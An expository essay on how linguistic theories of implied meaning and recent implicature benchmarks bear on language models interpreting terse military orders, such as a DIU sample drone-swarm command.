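# Implied Meaning in Language Models and the Reading of Terse Military Orders

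## What a short order says and what it leaves to the reader

A terse order is a short military directive that omits words, purpose or conditions, often uses abbreviations or code words, and relies on the reader to supply the rest. Officers and soldiers have long read such orders, and armed forces now want software to read them too. That software is most likely to be built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a prize contest for software that passes one person's spoken or typed commands to a group of unmanned vehicles. Breaking Defense's trade-press report *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes one of the sample commands in DIU's guidance to industry. The vehicles are to "hold position,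 conserve battery, and wait for further tasking". An "unless" clause at the end makes an exception if a threat crosses Line Bravo.

The command's fifteen words do not specify what counts as a threat, what the vehicles should do if one crosses, or why they should hold that position rather than another. The order still sounds complete, and an experienced subordinate would fill most of these gaps without noticing them.

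### Meaning more than the words

People fill gaps like these in ordinary talk. A man asks a colleague whether she is coming to dinner, she answers "I have an early flight", and he takes that as a no. The no is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it. The hearer works it out from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. If she adds "but I'll come for the first hour", she withdraws the no, though she still has an early flight. Linguists call it cancellation when a later remark withdraws or weakens an implicature without contradicting what the speaker literally said. Cancellation is a useful but rough test of where literal meaning stops.

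Requests are also often implied. An indirect request is one whose literal form is something else, such as a question ("Can you reach the salt?") or an observation ("It's cold in here"). A guest who only answered the question or agreed with the observation would miss the request. Understanding what is implied depends on common ground, which is what speaker and hearer take each other to know and accept. Old friends can understand "Usual place, six?" as a full invitation, but a stranger would learn almost nothing from it.

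The central implicature in the Line Bravo order comes from its "unless" clause. Literally, the clause only ends the duty to wait, but most readers will also infer that the vehicles should then move against the threat. The order implies this without stating it, since a commander could add "if one does, stay where you are and just report it" without contradiction.

### Four inferences

To act on such an order, a reader has to recognise it as a command, decode its jargon, fill in what the speaker left out and infer its purpose.

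An utterance's force is what it does, whether that is ordering, asking, warning or informing. "Hold position" is plainly an order. The force of the exception is less plain, since it could be a standing instruction to attack, a permission to use judgement, or only the limit of the instruction to wait. Over the radio, grammar is often no guide to force. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) writes procedures shared by the US services and publishes *Brevity* (2025), a dictionary of agreed code words. In it, GOGGLE is an order to put on night-vision goggles, or to take them off if "DE-" is added in front. GOGGLES, followed by a status, is a report that the goggles are on or off. ATTACK looks like an order but is a report that aircraft have committed to a strike on a ground target. CONTINUE means carry on with the present manoeuvre, and its definition expressly excludes any change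 in clearance to fire, so a pilot who took it as permission to fire would release weapons without authority.

Jargon is vocabulary that a reader must already have learned. "Line Bravo" is a name on a map, and a reader without the map cannot tell where the line is. "Threat" is more troublesome because it looks like ordinary English but is also an ALSSA code word for air-to-air use. The code word covers any untargeted HOSTILE, BANDIT or BOGEY within a briefed range of a friendly aircraft. A BOGEY is a contact whose identity is unknown, so an unidentified aircraft can be a THREAT without the sign of danger that the everyday word usually requires. The code sense probably does not apply to a plain-English command for a mixed group of drones and boats, but nothing in the wording rules it out.

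Another of the sample commands, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", could be misread in a similar way. The U.S. Army's *Operational Terms*, a glossary of approved vocabulary, defines an echelon as a formation that a unit takes up, with its elements at an angle to the left or right of the direction of attack. In the aviators' code, ECHELON is used to report that groups of detected aircraft are lined up behind and to one side of the nearest group.

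Above all, the speaker left out what should happen after a crossing. Army doctrine has lines for opposite responses. When the enemy crosses a trigger line, the defenders open fire. In the worked example in the U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023), the enemy should cover two kilometres in three minutes, and artillery needs three minutes from the call to the impact, so the battalion draws its trigger line about two kilometres beyond the point where it wants the shells to land. When the enemy crosses a disengagement line, the defenders fall back to their next position. Bravo could be either kind of line. The order also doesn't include a weapons control status, the standing rule on when a unit may shoot. Under WEAPONS FREE, a unit may fire at targets it has not identified as friendly, within the rules of engagement. Under WEAPONS HOLD, it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. A human crew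 would normally have one of these in force already and would use it to interpret the exception.

Purpose is the reason the drones are there. If fog comes down, drones watching a road should probably move to where they can see it, while drones lying in ambush should probably stay put. Purpose also limits how the other instructions should be carried out. A drone told to conserve battery could comply literally by switching off its sensors, but it could then no longer detect anything crossing the line.

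### How armies build orders

A sentence like this usually follows an operation order, the full document for a mission, which always has the same five paragraphs. The Civil Air Patrol, the volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, lists them in its training material as situation, mission, execution, service support, and command and signal. The material also distinguishes orders, which include the details of how to carry out a task, from commands, which do not. By that usage the Line Bravo sentence is a command, and the reader would already have the missing details in an order.

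Once an operation is under way, headquarters seldom reissue the whole order. Instead, they send a fragmentary order, spoken or written, which follows the sequence of the original and covers only the parts that have changed. An older Army manual, *Combat Orders*, treats warning orders (early notice of a coming mission) and fragmentary orders as the normal means of communicating in combat, and notes that a battalion's standing procedures can greatly shorten a written order. Orders are kept short partly because time is limited. Perez (2025) points out in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* that small-unit leaders may have one to two hours to plan after receiving a fragmentary order, whereas their schooling gives them four to eight.

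By convention, a fragmentary order leaves unchanged whatever it doesn't mention. If it doesn't mention supply, the existing supply arrangements stand. This resembles an implicature, but the reader doesn't have to infer it because the format fixes the meaning. In a free-standing command, the same omission could mean "as before", "use your judgement" or "I forgot". A machine that receives the Line Bravo sentence without the order it amends faces the same ambiguity, and nothing in the sentence shows whether it amends an earlier order or stands alone.

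Armies rely on commander's intent to cover what the documents don't foresee. This part of an order states the purpose of the operation and the result wanted. According to the U.S. Army glossary, it is meant to help subordinates reach that result without further orders, even when events depart from the plan. The glossary also lists both specified tasks and implied tasks, the profession's term for work that is expected but not written down. It also describes the confirmation brief, in which subordinate leaders check their understanding of an order by explaining it back to their commander immediately after receiving it.

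In the contest announcement, DIU (2026) also uses the phrase "commander's intent" and calls for software that can translate it from voice, text and touch into machine execution. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon group that is a partner in the contest, asks for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The Line Bravo order falls short of that standard because it gives a constraint, the battery, and a condition that ends the wait, but no desired effect. The confirmation brief may also be missing, since Breaking Defense notes that enemy jamming or terrain could cut the software off from any human it might query.

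Fixed definitions convey some of the meaning that intent does not. In *Tactics*, the U.S. Army lists 27 "tactical mission tasks", verbs and short phrases with specific meanings. To fix an enemy is to prevent it from moving from a specific location for a specific period, which does not include destroying it. To block an enemy is to deny it one avenue, so it can still move in any other direction. A unit that controls an area keeps enemy ground forces from moving through it but may still come under fire there, whereas a unit that secures the area must also stop the fire. Some definitions also require the speaker to give details. An order to interdict a route must specify the duration and exact effect, so a reader who knows the definition can notice an omission that an outsider would miss.

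"Hold" is not among the 27. Many words outside the list keep their common English meaning, and in common English a sentry who holds a position may be staying there or fighting to keep it. The nearest verb on the list is "retain", which means keeping the enemy from occupying or using the ground, and a unit with that task expects an attack. Whether the drones should leave when something stronger approaches depends on which meaning the commander intended. The U.S. Army also cautions that a task like "hold position", which describes only what friendly forces do, is rarely clear enough for a mission statement, and wants a purpose added.

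### Convention and inference

An older U.S. Army manual of terms argued that a common tactical language would let instructions pass rapidly with little risk of misunderstanding. When a convention fixes a term's meaning tightly, the order can be much shorter and the reader has to infer almost nothing. The code word DELTA, which ALSSA reserves for aircraft around ships, means hold and conserve fuel at the altitude and position given, so that one word conveys nearly everything in "hold position, conserve battery". HOLD FIRE means stop firing and destroy the missiles already in flight, while CEASE FIRE leaves those missiles flying. Nobody could work out this difference by reasoning about what a cooperative speaker must mean, so readers have to learn it beforehand.

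Much of the code depends on a briefing or on context for its meaning. ACTION means begin "a briefed attack sequence or maneuver", and BINGO is a fuel level that the crew agreed before take-off. Both words rely on common ground, so someone with the entire dictionary but no briefing would not know which attack or how much fuel. Other terms have several meanings, and the reader has to choose between them from context. In military text chat, "decon" can stand for either "deconflict" or "decontaminate". HOT has five listed senses, including a turn towards the expected threat and an area where fire is about to fall.

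Professionals also make mistakes with these terms. The Marine Corps Association's *Terminology and Graphics* describes a task that was "seize" in a Marine expeditionary force's order but became "secure" in the order of the division below it. The change is serious under the Army's definitions, because seizing ground requires an attack and securing it does not. A reader who correctly applied the definition of "secure" could still miss what the higher commander wanted, and could detect the error only from the task's purpose, if someone had written it down.

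So coded and plain orders both rely on convention and inference, but the Line Bravo order relies mostly on inference. Its only strictly conventional element is the name of the line. The rest is everyday English, so the reader must infer nearly everything it leaves out. ALSSA itself suggests that plain language may be the most effective choice for giving commands in text chat, particularly with new users, and Donovan wants it for machines. That is sensible advice for avoiding misused code words, but plain language also leaves the reader without set definitions of what "hold" and "threat" cover.

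A large language model is a program that developers first train on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. From this it learns what words usually mean and what usually follows them. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, which makes it more likely to treat what a user types as a request to carry out and to take the words in their most usual sense.

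Taking words in their usual senses is a good start with a dinner invitation, but a less certain one with "fix the enemy reserve". For several years researchers have tested how well language models recover implicatures and indirect requests, mostly with material from ordinary conversation. Those results should predict reasonably well how the models will read an order like the one about Line Bravo if the difficulty lies in the inference. If it lies in knowing the map, the briefing and the 27 tasks, a model could pass every conversational test and still misread when the order means the unit to leave its position.

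## What theories of implied meaning predict about clipped orders

Philosophers and linguists developed theories of implied meaning decades before large language models existed, mostly with everyday conversation in mind rather than military radio traffic. The theories still make fairly definite predictions about which parts of a short order should be easy to interpret and which should be hard.

### What a cooperative speaker leaves out

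Most of this work starts from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who gave the first philosophical analysis of implicature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. His Cooperative Principle is that people in a conversation contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that stage. He broke this down into maxims, which Davies (2000) lists. Under Quantity, a speaker gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, a speaker avoids saying what is false or lacks evidence. Relation is "be relevant", and Manner covers clarity and brevity. In Davies's example, someone asks whether there is another pint of milk and hears "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes". The reply doesn't literally answer the question, but the hearer assumes it is relevant, looks for the connection, and concludes that the milk has run out and more is coming.

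Grice allowed for talk that directs other people's actions as well as talk that exchanges information, as paraphrased in the blog post *H. P. Grice* (2020), but not all of his maxims apply well to orders. An order is neither true nor false, so the maxim of Quality barely applies. Quantity matters far more, because the reader of a terse order has to decide what the omissions mean.

Suppose a platoon leader tells a scout team only "Watch the bridge." The team could reason that he would have added "and report at once" if he wanted reports, so he wants them only to observe. They could also reason that scouts report what they see as a matter of course, so he didn't need to say it. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should say as much as the purpose requires and no more. The first argument relies on the "as much as" half and the second on the "no more" half, and the maxim doesn't determine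 which half applies.

Grice defined what is "required" relative to the purpose of the exchange, so knowing that purpose can settle how to read an omission. If the platoon leader wants warning of an attack, a silent team is useless to him. If he wants a traffic count for tomorrow's plan and fears that the enemy will detect any transmission, a team that reports gives itself away. A reader therefore needs at least a rough idea of the purpose to work out what an omission means, but short orders often omit the purpose too.

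### From a question to a request

The philosopher John Searle explained indirect requests through the conditions any request must meet. Course notes from the University of Mosul (2025) apply his four conditions to "Can you pass the salt?" The hearer can pass the salt (preparatory condition), the speaker wants the hearer to pass it (sincerity condition), the speaker is referring to a future act by the hearer (propositional content condition), and the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it (essential condition).

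Taken literally, "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about ability. Nobody at dinner has a reason to wonder whether a neighbour can pass the salt, so a cooperative speaker must have some other point. Ability is a precondition for a request, and people often want salt at dinner, so the hearer concludes that the speaker is probably asking for the salt.

On a radio net, this reasoning can fail at the second step. A company commander who asks "Can you cover the bridge from there?" may not know the answer, and may be choosing between two positions. A crew that takes the question as an order will leave ground it should be holding. Instruction training probably makes language models more likely to make this error.

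Most orders are imperatives, which leave little doubt about the speaker's aim, at least outside the code words that look like commands but are really reports. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* gives "Open the window" as a direct speech act that, in a suitable setting, can only be interpreted as a request. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that behaviour often leaves its aim unclear, since a deep bow could be a mark of respect, a response to indigestion or a search for a contact lens.

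A team can know that "Watch the bridge" is an order without knowing what watching includes. Searle's account therefore predicts that skill at supplying omitted content and purpose will matter more for interpreting clipped orders than skill with indirect requests.

### Ordinary words for the ordinary case

The linguist Laurence Horn built a theory on the conflict within Quantity. Speakers are under pressure to say enough, which lets hearers treat an omission as meaningful, but also to say no more than they must, which leaves hearers to fill in the obvious. In *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, Horn describes a "context-dependent dialectic" between economy and fullness. He credits the idea to Hermann Paul, who had written a century earlier that need determines how many words people use.

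This leads to what Horn called the division of pragmatic labour, in which ordinary expressions convey ordinary situations and unusual expressions convey unusual ones. The linguist Stephen Levinson split this pattern into two rules of thumb. *Affective Demonstratives and the Division of Pragmatic Labor* reports that, under these rules, a hearer should take a simple expression to mean the stereotypical case and odd wording as a sign that something is unusual.

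A sentry who hears "Stop the truck" will raise a hand and expect the driver to brake. "Cause the truck to stop" suggests that a hand signal won't be enough and that the sentry will need something else, perhaps spikes or gunfire. By the same rules, "Watch the bridge" means doing what a scout team normally does when it watches something, which probably includes reporting. "Keep the structure of the bridge under observation" suggests that the structure itself matters, perhaps because someone may try to blow it up.

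Both rules depend on what counts as normal, which varies with register, the style of language tied to a setting. Wording that would be strange in a kitchen may be routine in an operation order. A reader whose sense of normal comes from civilian text could see hidden significance in ordinary staff language, or miss a deliberate departure from it. In *Signalling Games Select Horn Strategies*, van Rooy argues that the division of labour is itself a convention. He explains it with signalling games, mathematical models in which a sender and a receiver settle on what each signal means. If he is right, readers rely partly on learned custom even when they infer meaning from plain language.

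A reader must already know what an agreed code word such as DELTA means, because its meaning is purely conventional. Skill at inference may even do harm here, by leading a reader to a plausible but wrong answer where a less fluent reader would have asked.

### When "if" becomes "only if"

Suppose the platoon leader adds "If tanks cross, open fire." The order leaves open what the team should do about trucks, but many hearers would take it to mean "only if tanks cross". Linguists call this strengthening conditional perfection. Their stock example is "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars", which suggests that you won't get the money if you don't mow it. The usual explanation is again Quantity, because if trucks also justified opening fire, a cooperative leader would have said "tanks or trucks".

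Even the literal meaning of a conditional order is disputed. *Imperative conditionals* surveys four accounts of sentences like "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine!" On one account, the speaker commands the hearer to make a conditional statement true. Taken strictly, this means the team could obey by keeping the tanks off the bridge, because the condition would then never be met. Two others treat the command as conditional, and the fourth treats the order as a hybrid of command and assertion.

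von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, separates two inferences that are easy to run together. The weaker one is that the speaker does not want the action no matter what, and he thinks hearers draw it reliably. His example is an aunt who promises a mediocre student $5 for a B in history. The student can infer that another C earns nothing, but would be foolish to avoid an A. Likewise, a team with orders to fire if a platoon crosses should hardly hold its fire because a whole company came instead.

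According to von Fintel, hearers infer the full "only if" only when the setting leads them to expect a complete list of conditions. He discusses a notice reserving a seat for passengers who are disabled or over 70, where nobody will be there to add to the list. Unlike a spoken command that the leader can add to a minute later, a written order to a unit about to lose radio contact resembles that notice.

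Boukendour, in *Discourse conditions for conditional perfection*, adds that the speaker must also have the authority to give the complete list. Promises and threats meet both conditions, because the speaker controls the outcome, while advice meets neither. Her cases don't include orders, but a commander decides when the unit fires and so has the authority. The expectation of a complete list is less certain. Boukendour finds a weaker effect in offers like "If it rains, I'll pick you up", where the hearer can't control the rain and has less need of a full list. The same largely applies to an order about enemy tanks, since the unit doesn't control whether they appear.

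Experiments support the idea that listeners consider what the speaker knows. In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner showed people videos of a woman pressing coloured buttons, each of which played an animal sound through her headphones. She then said that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. When she had tried all three buttons, 72% of responses were that the orange one did not bark. When she had not tried the orange one, the figure fell to 21%. In a separate experiment, the question she was answering also mattered. After a question about which button barks, 65% of responses took "if" to mean "only if", compared with 22% after a question about what the blue button does. An order should therefore sound more restrictive when it answers "When may we fire?" than when the same words answer "What do we do about tanks?"

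The claim that people hear "if" as "only if" holds for promises and well-informed speakers, but much less for bare instructions. Hilton, Bonnefon and Kemmelmeier (2001), in *Pragmatics at Work*, gave 39 business-school students rules such as offering help if a customer is touching some clothes, and asked what the rule required when the customer was not touching any. Only 8% thought it forbade them to help, and 13% gave the equivalent answer in a second scenario about choosing suppliers. Most thought they were free to decide.

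In their other experiment, Hilton and colleagues told students which mistake the speaker needed to avoid. In one scenario, a warship commander links a sonar blip to the launch of depth charges. In one version any submarine he misses may sink his ship, and in the other he risks destroying friendly or neutral vessels. Across this and three civilian scenarios, students rated the plain "if" wording 5.74 out of 7 for naturalness when misses were the danger, but 3.10 when false alarms were. They rated the wording "if not, then do not" 2.42 when misses were the danger and 4.91 when false alarms were. A reader who knows which mistake the commander fears can make a fair guess at whether an "if" order also forbids acting when the condition isn't met.

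The drone order about Line Bravo uses "unless", which works a little differently. Nadathur and Lassiter, in *Unless*, asked people to judge sentences like "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" against displays in which every red marble had a dot. When none of the blue marbles had dots, 98% accepted the sentence. When all of them did, 15% accepted it, while 67% accepted the version with "if it is not blue". When only some of the blue marbles had dots, acceptance of "unless" ranged from 41% to 66%. People evidently expect the exception to make some difference, but disagree about how much. "Unless" doesn't specify what difference, so a reader who expects the drones to attack is relying on what usually happens in such situations or on a guess at the order's purpose.

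### The bridge in numbers

None of these theories specifies how much weight to give an omission relative to the typical case. The rational speech act model sets that weight with probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents it as a way to turn Grice's prose reasoning into a working model that makes quantitative predictions about human behaviour.

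The model describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler, literal listener. In the formulas, *m* is a meaning and *u* an utterance. *P(m)* is the prior, how likely the reader thinks a meaning is before taking the particular words into account. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the values still need scaling to add up to 1. In the general form set out in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), the literal listener comes first:

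L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) × P(m)

Here ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the utterance literally fits the meaning and 0 if it doesn't, so this listener rules out what the words exclude and otherwise keeps the prior. The speaker then chooses words that would lead such a listener to the right meaning, allowing for their cost:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])

The rationality parameter α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best wording. With a large α the speaker nearly always does, and with a small one the speaker often chooses badly, as *Colors in Context* (2017) explains. Cost can stand for effort or airtime. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) charges a constant amount per word and fixes the rationality parameter at 1. The pragmatic listener, finally, works backwards from the speaker's choice:

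L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

In this example, "Watch the bridge" can mean either "observe only" or "observe and report at once." The leader could also have used either of two longer phrasings, each of which fits only one meaning. With α set to 1, the speaker's formula reduces to L₀ multiplied by a cost factor, which is 1 for the short order and 0.25 for each long one. Two readers hear the short order. Beforehand, one gives "report" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3.

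| Step | Prior of 0.9 | Prior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener: probability of "report" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of the short order if the leader means "report" | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.25) = 0.78 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.25) = 0.55 |
| Chance of the short order if the leader means "observe only" | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25) = 0.29 | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.25) = 0.74 |
| Pragmatic listener: probability of "report" | 0.96 | 0.24 |

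For the last row, the first reader multiplies 0.78 by 0.9 to get 0.70, and 0.29 by 0.1 to get 0.03. 0.70 is 96% of their total. The second reader's corresponding figures are 0.16 and 0.52, and 0.16 is 24% of their total.

Both readers reasoned in the same way and without error, but they reached opposite readings. The reasoning also pushed them further apart, because each assumed that the leader would add words only for the meaning that reader thought unlikely. This is Levinson's enrichment to the typical case, where each reader's prior determines what is typical. In this symmetrical example, the reasoning never moves a reader's probability across 0.5.

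If the readers assume a more skilled speaker, whichever of them is wrong becomes more confident. Raising α to 2 moves them to 0.98 and 0.22. Skill at inference therefore does not guarantee a correct reading. It works if the leader and the reader share a prior, which is a matter of common ground, but the reader cannot check this from the words alone.

A leader with no time would have used the short order whatever he meant, so its brevity is hardly evidence of what he meant. If the long phrasings become so hard to use that their factor drops to 0.01, as they might under fire, the readers finish at 0.91 and 0.30, almost where they began.

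Knowing a unit's code words can also change how a reader interprets an order in plain language. Suppose the unit has a one-word code for "observe and report at once" that replaces the long phrasing and takes no more effort to send than the short order. A reader who initially gives "report" a probability of 0.6 and doesn't know the code word raises it to 0.63 after reading the short order. A reader who starts at the same probability but knows the code word can see that the leader chose not to use it, and lowers the probability to 0.48.

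### Whose expectations has a model learned?

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), an experiment with language models, comes close to separating the reasoning from the prior. It used a party game in which a player sees a clue and guesses a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites. On a scale from hot to cold, the clue for a target of 70 was "Early winter", and people's average guess was 76.3. The researchers spread the targets roughly evenly along the scale, so expectations about the number itself would not have helped players guess it.

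The largest models came close to human accuracy, and adding an explicit rational speech act step did not significantly improve their guesses. Their guesses also varied less than people's. These results fit the view that capable models already do this kind of reasoning well, but a test with a flat prior can't show how they would handle an order whose meaning depends on what scouts normally do.

For standard tasks in a large, well-documented army, a model's prior for "report" may be as good as a lieutenant's. The US Army and ALSSA publish their manuals, and a model may well have learned from them, and from many military histories and memoirs, what an observation task usually includes. Its prior is less likely to be as good when an order depends on local knowledge, such as a battalion's standing procedures or last night's briefing, which no developer is likely to have had. A model could also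 define a term perfectly and still fall back on its everyday sense when the word appears in a six-word command, so tests of doctrinal knowledge can't show on their own how well it reads orders.

A better test would give officers and models the same situations and ask them to estimate how likely each possible task is before they see the order, then to interpret the order. If their estimates agree but their interpretations differ, the problem is in the inference. If their estimates already differ, the problem is in the prior, and adding a sentence to the prompt such as "observation posts in this battalion report every crossing at once" should make the model's interpretation match the officers'.

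The researchers should then reverse that sentence, so that the battalion forbids transmissions, and check that the model's reading reverses too. A model that still chose "report" would be following the doctrine it had learned rather than the instructions it was given. Some of the orders should also come from units whose procedures have never been published, because success on published doctrine would show only that the model has learned the expectations of the armies that publish it.

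## Controlled tests of implicature

Most tests of implied meaning in language models use everyday talk, with no map, briefing or code words to learn beforehand. Reading a military order requires the same kind of inference as well as specialised knowledge, so a model that fails these tests is unlikely to do better with an order, and one that passes may still misread it.

### The first benchmarks

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, gave models 600 short exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers "I have to work". The researchers made two versions of each exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". They scored most models on whether they assigned a higher probability to the version with the right ending. People averaged 86.2%.

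Without examples in the prompt, models trained only to predict text scored at most 61%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, scored 81.8%, and 86.5% when the prompt included five worked examples with the reasoning written out. It did worse when the implied meaning depended on the situation, as when someone offered a nightcap replies "I've gotta get up early", than when it depended on a word with a standard implication, such as "some". Models persistently misread the reply "You can't rely on it" to the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?", which implies that there is a bus.

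Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice questions in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* to see what kinds of mistakes models made. In one, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The options include the intended reading (she doesn't want to talk about it), a literal one (she thinks the latte is the best in town) and decoys, such as the man being good at making lattes. The researchers compared seven models with 374 people on seven kinds of material, including irony, metaphor and white lies. The largest models came close to people on some of it but did worst on humour, irony and replies like Jane's that openly break one of Grice's maxims. Their wrong answers were mostly the literal ones, so they had usually understood the words but not what the speaker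 meant by them.

Those models are now several generations old, and GPT-4 had already matched the average person on the yes-or-no test. More recent studies examine harder questions, such as whether a model changes its reading when the speaker takes back an implication, and whether it would have given the same answer without seeing the exchange.

### Taking an implication back

Suppose the platoon leader says "Watch the bridge" and the team assumes he wants reports. If he then adds "Radios are for emergencies tonight", he has withdrawn the implied instruction without mentioning it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built the first dataset for testing this kind of cancellation, which they call ImplicatureX. It has 271 items of four types:

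- 46 scalar implicatures, which are inferences from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one, here from "some" to "not all". They come from recorded telephone conversations.
- 31 discourse implicatures from Wall Street Journal articles, where the reader has to supply an unstated causal link.
- 144 synthetic conversations of two turns, mostly a question and an indirect answer, from earlier test sets that include the ones Ruis and Hu used.
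- 50 natural conversations, again from the telephone recordings. One speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that they play there, and then "Unfortunately the house is taking up time."

In the natural conversations, the speakers cancelled their own implications, but the researchers wrote the cancelling remarks for the other types. Two trained linguists checked the items. Ninety crowd workers then rated how likely each implied meaning was on a scale from 1 to 7. Five people rated each item with the cancelling remark, and five rated it without. Because people use such scales differently, the researchers converted each rating to its distance from that person's average.

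In the scoring, let *b* be the implied belief, *c* the context, *u* the utterance that implies *b*, and *u*× the remark that cancels that implication. *P*(*b*) is the probability that a model answers "True" when asked whether *b* is a correct interpretation.

- Recognition: *P*(*b* | *c*, *u*) > *P*(not *b* | *c*, *u*)
- Cancellation: *P*(*b* | *c*, *u*, *u*×) < *P*(*b* | *c*, *u*)
- Belief update: both conditions hold for the same item.

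A model therefore counts as recognising an implicature if it gives "True" a higher probability than "False", and as recognising a cancellation if the probability of "True" then falls by any amount. People count as recognising an implicature if the average of the five ratings is above zero on the converted scale, and as recognising a cancellation if that average then falls.

The researchers tested open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They ran the GPT and Qwen 3 models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Their main comparison covers the largest and newest model of each kind.

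| Type | Recognition: people | Recognition: best large model | Update: people | Update: best large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1.00 | 1.00 (Gemma 3 27B) | 1.00 | 0.93 (Qwen 3 32B) |
| Discourse | 0.90 | 0.94 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.90 | 0.87 (Qwen 3 32B) |
| Synthetic conversation | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 0.90 | 0.76 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |
| Natural conversation | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.72 | 0.40 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |

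Models match people on scalar and discourse implicature but do worse than people on implicature in conversation, especially real conversation. Every model in the main comparison except Llama 3.3 70B recognised fewer than half of the implicatures from real conversation.

The expected answer to the recognition question is always "True", so a score below 0.5 means that a model answered "False" too often, and a model that usually answers "True" could score well without understanding anything. Some small models may have done so. Gemma 3 4B recognised 0.70 of the natural implicatures, more than any of the large models, but it also accepted 0.92 of the same beliefs when it was shown no conversation. Qwen 3 4B matched the human score of 0.78 on natural conversation but scored only 0.59 on synthetic conversation, which people find easier.

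The human participants were also scored more leniently than the models. A belief counts as recognised if people rated it above their own average, and half of the main items they rated included a cancelling remark that pulled the average down. A reader who thought "probably, but I'm not sure" could pass on that scale and still answer "False" to the models' question. Averaging five people's ratings also removes many individual mistakes. These differences probably explain some of the gap in recognition, though it is hard to say how much.

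### Right answers without the utterance

The researchers also asked each model about the implied beliefs alone, without the context or utterance. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 1.00 on the scalar items. One of these beliefs is that some, but not all, places "nail them for tax", which anyone might guess without the conversation. A perfect scalar score is therefore not evidence that a model inferred anything from the speaker's choice of "some".

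This is the effect of the prior in the rational speech act model. Like the reader of "Watch the bridge" who already expected "report", a language model can reach the right answer whether or not the words support it.

The same control gives a more favorable result for GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose answers clearly changed when it read the conversation. On synthetic conversations, it accepted 0.44 of the beliefs without the exchange and 0.81 with it. On natural conversations, the figure rose from 0.20 to 0.44. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar recognition score on synthetic conversations, 0.77, but it accepted more of the beliefs, 0.88, without the exchange.

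### Does GPT-5.4 cling to its beliefs?

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then replaced the cancelling remark with other follow-ups. They report that on natural conversations, GPT-5.4 maintained its belief 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but updated correctly only 32% of the time after a remark that either cancelled or strengthened the implicature. Their detailed results for cancelling remarks give 34% with thinking on and 28% with it off. They conclude that current models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them.

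This would be a serious fault in a machine that takes orders, since fragmentary orders exist to change what a unit already believes, but the 0.96 and the 0.32 measure different things. A model "maintains" a belief if it stays on the same side of the halfway mark, even when it is only continuing to reject an implicature that it rejected from the start, as GPT-5.4 did with more than half of these items. Qwen 3 0.6B, which rejected every implicature in the dataset, scored a perfect 1.00 for maintaining its beliefs.

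The researchers' method makes updating harder to detect in the GPT models. They could read exact probabilities from the open models, so a fall from 0.990 to 0.989 counted as an update. For the GPT models, they took ten answers per item and used the share that were "True", which moves in steps of 0.1. This score cannot rise after a strengthening remark if all ten answers were already "True", or fall after a cancelling remark if none were. Modest changes can also go undetected, because a model whose real probability has dropped to 0.95 will still give ten "True" answers about 60% of the time.

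These limits show in the results. When the researchers replaced the natural cancelling remarks with blunt denials of the implied belief, GPT-5.4 still registered a fall in only 0.50 of cases, while Qwen 2.5 32B registered one in 0.94. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have misunderstood half of these denials. It had accepted only 0.44 of the beliefs in the first place, so many of the rest probably had no room to fall. On the discourse items, where it accepted 0.90 of the beliefs, its strengthening score with thinking off was zero, as expected if it was already certain. Using exact probabilities inflates the open models' scores. Qwen 3 0.6B recognised no implicature and still scored 0.52 for cancellation on natural conversations, because a probability that drifts at random falls about half the time.

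Dividing the joint score by the recognition score helps separate failures to recognise an implicature from failures to update after it is cancelled. Qwen 3 32B Thinking recognised 21 of the 50 natural implicatures and lowered its belief in 20 of them after the cancellation. People recognised 39 and lowered their belief in 36. On these numbers, Qwen's difficulty is almost entirely in recognition. GPT-5.4 Thinking updated 17 of the 22 it recognised, and coarse sampling could account for some or all of the other five.

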